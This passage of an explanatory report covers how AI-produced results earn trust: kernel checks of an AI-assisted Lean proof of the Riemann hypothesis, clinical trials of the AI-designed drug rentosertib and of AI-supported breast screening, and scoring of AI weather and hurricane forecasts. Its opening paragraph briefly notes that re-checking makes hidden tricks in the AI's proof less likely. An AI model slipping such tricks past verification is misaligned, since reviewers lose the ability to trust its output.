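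Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, tested the compact edition the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the official comparison tool ran for five hours and confirmed the five statements, and that all six kernels accepted the proof, including a version of Lean's own kernel with extra protection against memory errors. The Waterloo computers could not run the tool in its sandbox, but Sutherland ran it in the sandbox elsewhere and got the same result. The same company and AI system produced both the original and the compact edition, so the compact edition is not a second discovery. It does make hidden tricks less likely, because they would have had to survive a cut of more than 99% and then pass every kernel again.

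Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. The first version, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide covers only the original Riemann hypothesis and aims for the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It leaves the main inequality unproved, reducing it to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and identifies what it takes from the Lean files.

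The guide does outline the argument and show where the difficulty lies. It also raises the reverse of the problem that Bastounis and colleagues raised. The prose is now a translation of the Lean proof, which is the reliable text, and no kernel can confirm that the two match, so mathematicians will have to check that by reading.

Mathematicians are eager to understand the proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge, the audience packed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and he plans to give talks and write it up properly himself.

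The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000. The institute responded to the proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the news historic but is not yet paying the prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules. Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

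## Clinical trials of an AI-designed drug and of AI-supported breast screening

Drug regulators demand less understanding than the Clay Mathematics Institute. A company must show that a medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it, but does not have to explain how it works. Doctors therefore have long experience testing treatments that nobody fully understands. Their main method, the randomised controlled trial, works just as well when the treatment comes from an AI system.

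Researchers have recently run clinical trials of rentosertib, a lung drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI, and of software that helps radiologists read breast scans. The screening trial has produced much firmer results so far, but its results are likely to go out of date sooner.

### How Insilico found rentosertib

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. When Insilico began testing rentosertib in patients, doctors had two drugs for the disease, nintedanib and pirfenidone, which slow the decline but do not reverse it.

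Insilico used two AI programs in turn. The first, PandaOmics, ranks proteins as possible drug targets. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), it combined measurements from scarred tissue with networks of known protein interactions, scientific papers, patents and a score for relevance to ageing. TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring and inflammation, came top in one of its rankings. Few researchers had considered TNIK as a target for this disease.

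The second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules that might block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that researchers first worked out the structure of part of the enzyme. The software then proposed molecules that would form a hydrogen bond at one spot and fill a deep pocket with a water-repelling group. Feng Ren and colleagues at Insilico report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to choosing a candidate drug. They then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

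Rentosertib blocks TNIK, and biologists have a plausible account of why this should reduce scarring. It is harder to retrace why the software selected this target and this molecule over all the others. The biologists' account could also be wrong, and Ren and colleagues note that earlier targets for the disease had not led to effective treatments.

### The phase 2a trial

Insilico's first trial in patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. It enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China and assigned them by chance to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was to test safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives these figures for adverse events, which are medical problems that arise during treatment, whatever their cause:

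| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Patients with a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

Insilico considers the safety goal met because the overall rates were similar. The last column is less reassuring, although the numbers are too small to be conclusive. If the ten serious cases in the placebo and 60 mg groups had been split by chance alone, seven or more would have fallen in the 60 mg group about 15% of the time. The investigators reported that serious events they attributed to the treatment were rare and about equally common in every group.

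The signs of liver problems were clearer. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of whom were also taking nintedanib. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the course, compared with 88% of the placebo group.

The trial attracted attention for its result on forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after the deepest possible breath. Capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). The groups therefore differed by about 119 mL. The 95% range for that difference, roughly calculated from the two intervals, is about −10 to 250 mL, so the data are compatible with a large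 benefit and, just barely, with none.

There are other reasons for caution. If the patients who left the 60 mg group were doing worse than those who stayed, the average may overstate the drug's benefit. BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*, which covered the company's first announcement, gave a fall of 62.3 mL for the placebo group, three times the published figure, but the same result for the 60 mg group. All the patients lived in China, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. Results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

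The trial was not a fully independent check, because the paper's corresponding author, Alex Zhavoronkov, was Insilico's chief executive. However, hospital doctors treated the patients, and the journal had the paper reviewed. The trial gave good grounds for running a larger one, but not for prescribing the drug.

### Phase 3, and a rival with a disputed label

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in that larger trial had received a dose. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and give them either rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the design "surprisingly traditional". Zhavoronkov told reporters that Insilico had reached a candidate drug in as little as nine months, but that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The first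 patient will not complete the course until September 2027, and the full results will take longer.

Rentosertib has orphan-drug status from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and breakthrough-therapy status from China's regulator, according to 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点，英矽智能Rentosertib完成III期临床首例患者入组给药* (2026). Orphan status brings incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases, and breakthrough status speeds up development and review, but neither is an approval.

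Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. In December 2025 it succeeded in two phase 3 trials, in which more than half of the patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* reports that the trials also met all 44 of their ranked secondary goals, including comparisons with an older pill. In June 2026 zasocitinib beat Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme, in a direct comparison. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of over a third of patients, more than twice the share for Sotyktu. In late July Takeda was still planning to submit its latest phase 3 data to the FDA (AJMC, 2026).

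Sources differ on whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed. Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025) describes it that way in the headline. Nine months later, Insilico presented its own trial as the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, which can be true only if zasocitinib does not qualify. Zasocitinib could reasonably be excluded because its target, the enzyme TYK2, was already well known, and because its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, used machine learning alongside Schrödinger's software, which simulates the physics of how molecules bind. In July, Zhavoronkov contrasted rentosertib with "me-better molecules for known targets", without naming zasocitinib. The narrower claim that rentosertib is the first drug in phase 3 with both a target and a molecule from AI is easier to defend.

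Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed matters for judging how good AI is at finding drugs, since it would be the field's clearest late-stage success, but it makes no difference to a patient with psoriasis, because the trials tested the pill itself. The rest of the record is mixed. Buntz cites analyses in which AI-derived drugs passed phase 2 about 40% of the time, much like other drugs. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but also describes failures such as Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial. So far, knowing that a drug came from AI is not a reason to expect it to work.

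### How a trial can ignore the mechanism

A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcome with the drug and the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so randomised trials compare groups of patients instead.

To see why chance has to pick the groups, imagine a lung drug that does nothing at all. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have mild disease and will each lose 100 mL of lung capacity in a year, and 500 have severe disease and will each lose 300 mL. Doctors prefer to try the drug on fitter people, so they give it to 400 mild patients and 100 severe ones. The treated patients lose an average of

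(400 × 100 + 100 × 300) / 500 = 140 mL

and the untreated patients lose 260 mL. The useless drug appears to save 120 mL.

If a computer assigns the same patients at random, each group contains about 250 mild and 250 severe cases and loses about 200 mL, so the false benefit disappears. Statisticians could also have removed it by adjusting for severity, but only if they had known that severity mattered and had measured it. Random assignment works without a theory of the disease because it balances the groups, on average, for age, smoking, genes and every other influence, including those that nobody has thought of.

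Let *Y*₁ be a patient's outcome with the drug and *Y*₀ the outcome without it. The average effect is E[*Y*₁] − E[*Y*₀], where E is the average over all the patients. With random assignment, the mean outcomes of the treated and untreated groups are unbiased estimates of E[*Y*₁] and E[*Y*₀], respectively. The calculation uses no information about TNIK or Insilico's software.

Some imbalance remains by chance, but it shrinks as the groups grow. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the typical error. If Insilico splits its 320 patients equally, each group will be about nine times as large as those in phase 2a. That would cut the error to about a third, provided patients vary as much as they did before.

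Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, and blinding helps keep them alike afterwards. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. Blinding matters for forced vital capacity because the result depends partly on how hard the patient blows, and someone who believes they are on a promising new drug may blow harder. Doctors who knew the assignments might also give one group more attention. Side effects can undermine blinding, for example if many patients on the drug get diarrhoea and guess why.

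The third safeguard is to choose the main outcome before seeing any results. Suppose researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who chose the main outcome afterwards could report that one and leave out the rest. A public registry entry lets outsiders check whether the researchers reported the outcome they had chosen.

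These safeguards also restrict a company that wants its drug to succeed, although outsiders still have to trust that it ran the trial as described. Regulators can check this by inspecting hospital records. Governments have sometimes tested policies with the same kind of trial.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Sweden invites women to regular mammography, and two radiologists normally read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading supported by an AI system called Transpara. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results.

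Transpara is a neural network that gives each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also supported the radiologists' decisions. At least one radiologist therefore looked at every scan, and the trial tested radiologists working with the software rather than the software alone. The radiologists could not be blind to the trial group because they were using the software's output.

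| | With AI | Standard reading | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | yes |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | no |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | yes |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | no |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, summarises the earlier analysis that produced the detection rates. The analysis also found that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The increase in detections was not yet clear in the first 80,033 women, when the rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

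The main outcome of the final analysis was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met this criterion. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptions, not as tests.

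Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, calculated here as cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Overdiagnosis, which means finding a tumour that would never have harmed the woman, also raises this figure.

The rates suggest that possible overdiagnosis deserves attention. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists using AI found roughly 74 more cancers at screening, but their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would have been about 33. Most of the extra tumours would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next round. Finding a slow-growing cancer two or four years early may still save a life. The expert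 panel thinks the extra detections suggest a real benefit, since most of the tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That they were invasive supports the panel's view, but overdiagnosis would also be expected to produce small tumours that have not spread. Distinguishing benefit from overdiagnosis would require longer follow-up of advanced cancers and deaths.

A programme short of radiologists can use the AI system to save reading time before that answer is known, because the trial found no increase in false alarms and ruled out a large increase in missed cancers. The trial is strong evidence for using it, even though nobody can fully explain its individual scores.

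### When the software changes

If rentosertib gets through phase 3, patients in 2035 will take the same molecule as the patients in the trial. Factories can test each batch against the drug's chemical formula. Software, by contrast, can change after a trial. The Swedish radiologists used Transpara version 1.7, and there is already a version 2.1.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two versions on past scans from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, while the older version gave it to 87.1%. The shares for interval cancers were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). Under the Swedish rule, the update would send about six more in every hundred screen-detected cancers to a second radiologist. That is probably an improvement,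 but the trial did not test version 2.1, and a future update could lower scores instead.

The setting can change even when the software does not. A clinic may buy scanners from another manufacturer, which produce slightly different images, or invite younger women, whose denser breast tissue makes tumours harder to see. Radiologists may also read less carefully once they are used to seeing low scores. A drug can also be used under new conditions, because doctors prescribe it to older and sicker people than those in the trial, often with other medicines. But its manufacturer cannot change the drug for every patient overnight, as a software company can with an update.

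### What monitoring after approval adds

Monitoring drugs after approval mainly finds harms too rare for a trial to detect. If all 320 patients in Insilico's phase 3 trial took rentosertib and none had a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction could still be almost 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. Once a drug is approved, doctors and patients report suspected reactions to the regulator, and researchers can search health records for patterns.

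Screening programmes can record which version of the software scored each scan, how often radiologists recall women for further tests, and how many cancers they find. They can break these figures down by clinic, scanner and age group. A sudden rise in recalls at one clinic can reveal a fault within weeks. Interval cancers take much longer to count. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared more than three years later. A software company may therefore replace a version before anyone knows how many cancers radiologists missed while using it.

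Tests on stored scans, like the Norwegian comparison, are much quicker. A screening programme can run a new version on old scans with known outcomes and look for differences before any woman depends on it. In the United States, the FDA can also approve a plan for specified future updates together with the original device, so the manufacturer need not apply again for each one, though the plan's value depends on the tests it requires.

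Unlike randomised trials, monitoring usually lacks a comparison group chosen by chance. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on the use of AI in Germany's national screening programme. Studies of routine practice like this cover more clinics than most trials can, but if radiologists decide when to use AI, the women whose scans they read with it may differ from the others. Similarly, if detection rises after a software update, the cause may be the new version, or the women screened may have been older. A screening programme could solve this problem by running a small trial within its routine work, assigning women at random to the old or the new version for a few months.

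### London's case for accuracy over explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should not reject a more accurate AI system just because nobody can explain its decisions. London pointed out that much of medicine is in the same position. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works, and experienced doctors often adjust a patient's treatment using judgement they could not explain.

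London also thinks explanations in medicine are frequently worse than the results they are meant to explain. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. By the time trials showed the theory was false, many women had undergone needlessly drastic operations. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, forms of vitamin A that researchers expected to protect them. They developed cancer more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

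London concludes from this that demands for explanation should depend on how well a field understands its subject. Engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand, so it is reasonable to expect them to do so. Medical knowledge of causes is much less complete. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to follow, some patients will be misdiagnosed as a result, and the system's explanations may not be reliable anyway.

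London wants regulators to approve AI only for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after trials that compare it with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. He gives the example of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. In the training data, these patients died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but using it as a reason to send them home would have been deadly. Critics use the case to argue for systems that people can interpret. London instead recommends finding out exactly which question can be answered from the data and using the system only for that.

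The Swedish trial is close to what London asked for. It tested one task against standard care, with an outcome that matters to the women. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, reaches a similar but more cautious position. It finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. Transpara did not act on its own in Sweden, since a radiologist read every scan. (Patients may also want explanations for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy, such as having a say in their own treatment.)

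### Will the result hold for other patients?

The most serious reply to London is that doctors rarely treat the average trial participant. They have to judge whether a result carries over to someone older, sicker or on other drugs, and knowing the mechanism helps them do that. For example, how lithium affects mood is still unclear, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the body. This knowledge makes lithium much safer to use, because doctors can predict that kidney disease, dehydration or certain blood-pressure drugs will let it build up to a poisonous level, and they check patients' blood.

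More trials cannot fully replace such knowledge. A doctor might want separate results for rentosertib by sex, by two age groups, by two levels of severity and by whether the patient takes nintedanib, pirfenidone or neither. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 kinds of patient. With 320 people in the trial, there would be about 13 of each kind, some of them on placebo, which is far too few for separate results.

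Saintsing reports in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that in phase 2a, rentosertib brought no additional benefit to patients who were already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. In patients who took neither, the highest dose raised lung capacity by 187.8 mL, according to Buntz, but those patients were a small part of a group of 18. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the trial, said that before a larger one "I'd want to explain why they're not seeing additivity". If the drugs block the same process, there may be little point in combining them, but if one changes how the body absorbs or breaks down the other, a different dose might help. These explanations call for different trials, and the average result doesn't show which one Insilico should run.

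London could answer that a mechanism is itself a theory, and that doctors who extrapolate from theories have often been wrong, as the surgeons who removed too much tissue were. But a later trial weakened one of London's own examples. In 2019 London cited the repeated failure of drugs aimed at amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, as a sign that the theory behind them might be false. Three years later, a trial found that lecanemab, which removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by about a quarter over 18 months. The benefit is modest and the drug can cause bleeding in the brain, but researchers would probably have given up sooner without a mechanism to guide them.

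Knowledge of mechanisms is therefore most useful for deciding what to test next and for treating patients whom no trial has covered. It is a poor substitute for a trial that someone could run. This makes London's argument stronger for scan-reading software than for drugs. A hospital that doubts Transpara works on its new scanner can run the software on several thousand stored images from that scanner and count the errors within days, provided it knows which women turned out to have cancer. Testing whether rentosertib works in patients with kidney disease would require another trial, which could take years, and in the meantime doctors have to reason from what is known about the drug and the body.

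## AI weather forecasts and their daily scores

Weather services can build up a track record for a new model faster than almost anyone else who uses AI, because they forecast often and learn within days how far off each forecast was. The Swedish screening trial, by contrast, needed more than three years to count the cancers that radiologists had missed. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) both began using AI models in their daily work, based on the models' track records, while keeping their physical models running.

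### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from an estimate of the current wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. It solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate conditions a few minutes later, and repeats this until it has a forecast for next week. Nobody follows the billions of calculations, but a meteorologist can explain what each equation represents and why the model produces heavy rain over a mountain range.

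An AI model starts from a similar estimate but doesn't solve those equations. Engineers train it on decades of records by giving it the state of the atmosphere at a past moment, having it predict the state a few hours later, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the finished model forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as new starting points. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own". If one of them predicts a hurricane over Florida on Friday, a forecaster has no physical derivation to inspect.

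AI weather models still depend on physical models for their data. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and start their forecasts from either ERA5 or ECMWF's estimate of current conditions. ECMWF produces both datasets by combining observations with a physical model. A bad starting estimate can therefore spoil both AI and physical forecasts.

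### How to score a forecast

Suppose the noon temperature was 11°C on Sunday and then 16, 14 and 19°C on the next three days. A model forecast 14, 15 and 16°C for those three days. It missed by 2, 1 and 3 degrees, so its average error was 2 degrees. Many researchers prefer the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight and here is √((4 + 1 + 9)/3), or about 2.2 degrees.

Two degrees may be good in a changeable week and poor in a settled one, so forecasters compare the error with that of a crude baseline. Someone who forecast the same temperature as the day before would have missed by 5, 2 and 5 degrees, an average of 4. The model's skill is its percentage improvement on that:

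100 × (4 − 2) / 4 = 50%

The NHC scores hurricane track forecasts the same way. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines track error as the distance between the forecast and actual positions of a storm's centre. The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, official two-day forecasts had an average track error of 99 km, compared with 353 km for the baseline, which gives a skill of 72%.

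Probabilities need a different score, because a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. The Brier score counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and averages the squared differences from the forecast:

| Day | Chance of rain | Did it rain? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| Tuesday | 30% | no | 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 60% | no | 0.36 |
| Thursday | 10% | no | 0.01 |
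| Friday | 90% | yes | 0.01 |

The average is 0.51/5, or about 0.10, where 0 would be perfect. A forecaster who said 40% every day, which was the true share of wet days, would have scored 0.24. Confident mistakes raise the score most. A forecast of 100% on Wednesday would have added 1 to the total instead of 0.36. In the long run, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they really believe.

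Forecasters also check calibration, which means that it should rain about 30% of the times they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes far more than five days. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center made 664 forecasts of whether disturbed weather in the Atlantic would become a cyclone. Its two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but cyclones formed within seven days more often than its 10 to 30% forecasts implied.

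An AI model can produce probabilities by making many slightly different forecasts, known as an ensemble. If 20 of 50 forecasts predict hurricane-force winds in a town, the estimated chance is 40%.

### ECMWF's two systems

ECMWF supplies forecasts to weather services across Europe and beyond. ECMWF (2025) put its AI model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physical model, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including cyclone tracks. An AIFS forecast also took roughly a thousandth of the energy of a physical-model forecast. On 1 July ECMWF (2025) added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, again with gains of up to 20%.

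Those are the best cases. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports more typical results, with AIFS errors 5 to 15% lower than the physical model's in the medium range for most of the weather variables it scored. Users also gave favourable feedback in an ECMWF newsletter, noting that AI forecasts were more accurate for many quantities and changed less from one run to the next. They welcomed the scores that ECMWF had published to help them build trust.

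A good record on one quantity may not extend to another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AIFS was excellent at forecasting hurricane tracks in 2025 but had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity, the speed of a storm's strongest winds. Anyone who trusted its intensity forecasts because its tracks were good would have badly underestimated a hurricane's strength. ECMWF's physical model was little better at intensity, so the problem wasn't unique to AI. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that reduced the AI model's intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, though it did not yet apply to the ensemble.

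### DeepMind's first season at the hurricane center

The NHC issues an official forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Its forecasters compare many models, as well as model averages called consensus aids, before deciding on a track. 2025 was the first year they used AI models in real time. The most successful was a cyclone model that Google DeepMind developed with the NHC.

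*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that DeepMind trained on ECMWF's global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The cyclone database matters because the global data are too coarse to show a storm's peak winds. The model produces an ensemble of 50 or more forecasts, up to 15 days ahead.

Cangialosi and colleagues scored it against the other models on exactly the same forecasts. Their average track errors for 2025, in kilometres, were:

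| | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 123 | 321 | 84 | 162 |
| NHC official forecast | 151 | 312 | 97 | 207 |
| Best-known consensus aid (HCCA) | 162 | 301 | 106 | 225 |
| ECMWF physical model | 190 | 323 | 131 | 252 |
| US physical model (GFS) | 238 | 671 | 145 | 295 |
| Baseline | 544 | 794 | 428 | 748 |

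The NHC's report says DeepMind "slightly outperformed" its forecasters in the Atlantic over the first three days, though DeepMind's error at three days was 18% lower than theirs. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and usually less accurate in the eastern Pacific.

The five-day Atlantic column is weaker evidence than its 59 forecasts suggest, because they come from at most eleven storms. Forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart tend to share the same error, so they are not the independent cases that the 3/*n* rule requires. The official forecasters could also look at DeepMind's output, so the table does not compare people working alone with a machine.

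Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin, who scored the forecasts, are also co-authors of DeepMind's paper. This overlap matters less than it would in a drug trial, because DeepMind has published its forecasts in real time since June 2025, and anyone can compare them with where the storms went.

### What forecasters kept as a cross-check

The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that the National Hurricane Center tested AI models with partners before using any of them for operational decisions, then added them to its existing tools as guidance. Hogsett said that the official forecast remained more skilful than any individual model, but DeepMind's 2025 track scores do not support this. Hogsett's better argument for keeping the older models was that they make different kinds of errors from the AI models.

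The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose two forecasts each have a typical error of 100 km, with no consistent bias, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The typical error of their average is

100 × √((1 + *r*)/2) km

If both models always make the same mistake, *r* is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the error. If *r* is 0.5, the error falls to 87 km, and if the errors are unrelated, it falls to 71 km. Alet and colleagues found that DeepMind's errors were often less correlated with those of physical models than the physical models' errors were with each other. Adding DeepMind to the NHC's standard consensus reduced track errors by an average of 28% and intensity errors by 6%. For intensity several days ahead, the consensus without DeepMind was more accurate than DeepMind alone, so the older models were adding accuracy as well as reassurance.

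Forecasters also want to know why an AI model makes a particular forecast. Hogsett said this was being actively researched and expected a more complete answer in a few years. The NHC is using the models in the meantime.

### The 2026 season

Preliminary scores for 2026 strengthened DeepMind's record. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) cites figures Franklin compiled for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% lower than the NHC's at five days, and the two were about equally accurate on intensity.

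In October, Hurricane Isaias divided the models. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that physical models favoured a slower, weaker storm that would strike near Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models pointed to Alabama or the Florida panhandle. Isaias came ashore at Destin, in the panhandle, on 9 October. DeepMind had the closest location and, three days ahead, was within a few hours of the right time. The main physical ensembles were late by a day or more. (The analysis comes from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the NHC.)

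NHC forecasters shifted Isaias's forecast track east on 7 October but kept it west of both DeepMind's average forecast and the HCCA consensus aid, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Their caution probably made the forecast somewhat less accurate.

Caution had worked better a month earlier, when Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii. DeepMind's forecasts jumped back and forth while the NHC's moved steadily east. DeepMind had the lower average error over the whole storm, but Franklin thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the season's evidence comes from the Pacific.

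### Removing the strongest storms

A model's track record covers only the weather that occurred while its forecasts were being scored, and the most dangerous storm may be stronger than any on record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from an AI model's training data to test how it would forecast storms stronger than those it was trained on.

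The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, from scratch on weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. For another, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which excluded nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and about a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether a smaller training set would itself make the forecasts worse. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

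The two versions trained with strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though their predicted storms were somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, it showed the storm weakening. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in a day, but every forecast from this version had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3.

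Nothing in the output indicated a problem. All three versions scored about equally well on everyday global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong storms predicted cyclone tracks as well as the full one. A weather service that looked only at those scores could have chosen the defective model.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions with strong tropical cyclones removed from only one ocean. These did much better, apparently because strong Atlantic and Pacific cyclones resemble each other. Intense storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure and were in the training data for every version, but they did not help because different physical processes drive them.

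Even the version trained on all the data did not reproduce the balance between wind and pressure that physics requires near a storm's centre, so its reasonably good forecasts were not evidence that it had learned the physics.

The experiment tested one older model, and today's models have Category 5 storms in their training data. Three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5 in 2025, and DeepMind's model still matched the official intensity forecasts. NOAA slides show that it was also the best model for the track of one of them, Melissa. The experiment's warning applies to storms outside the range of a model's training data.

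### Record heat, cold and wind

Newer models have the same weakness. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physical model with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The researchers looked for places where the weather in 2018 or 2020 had broken the local record for that month since 1979. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

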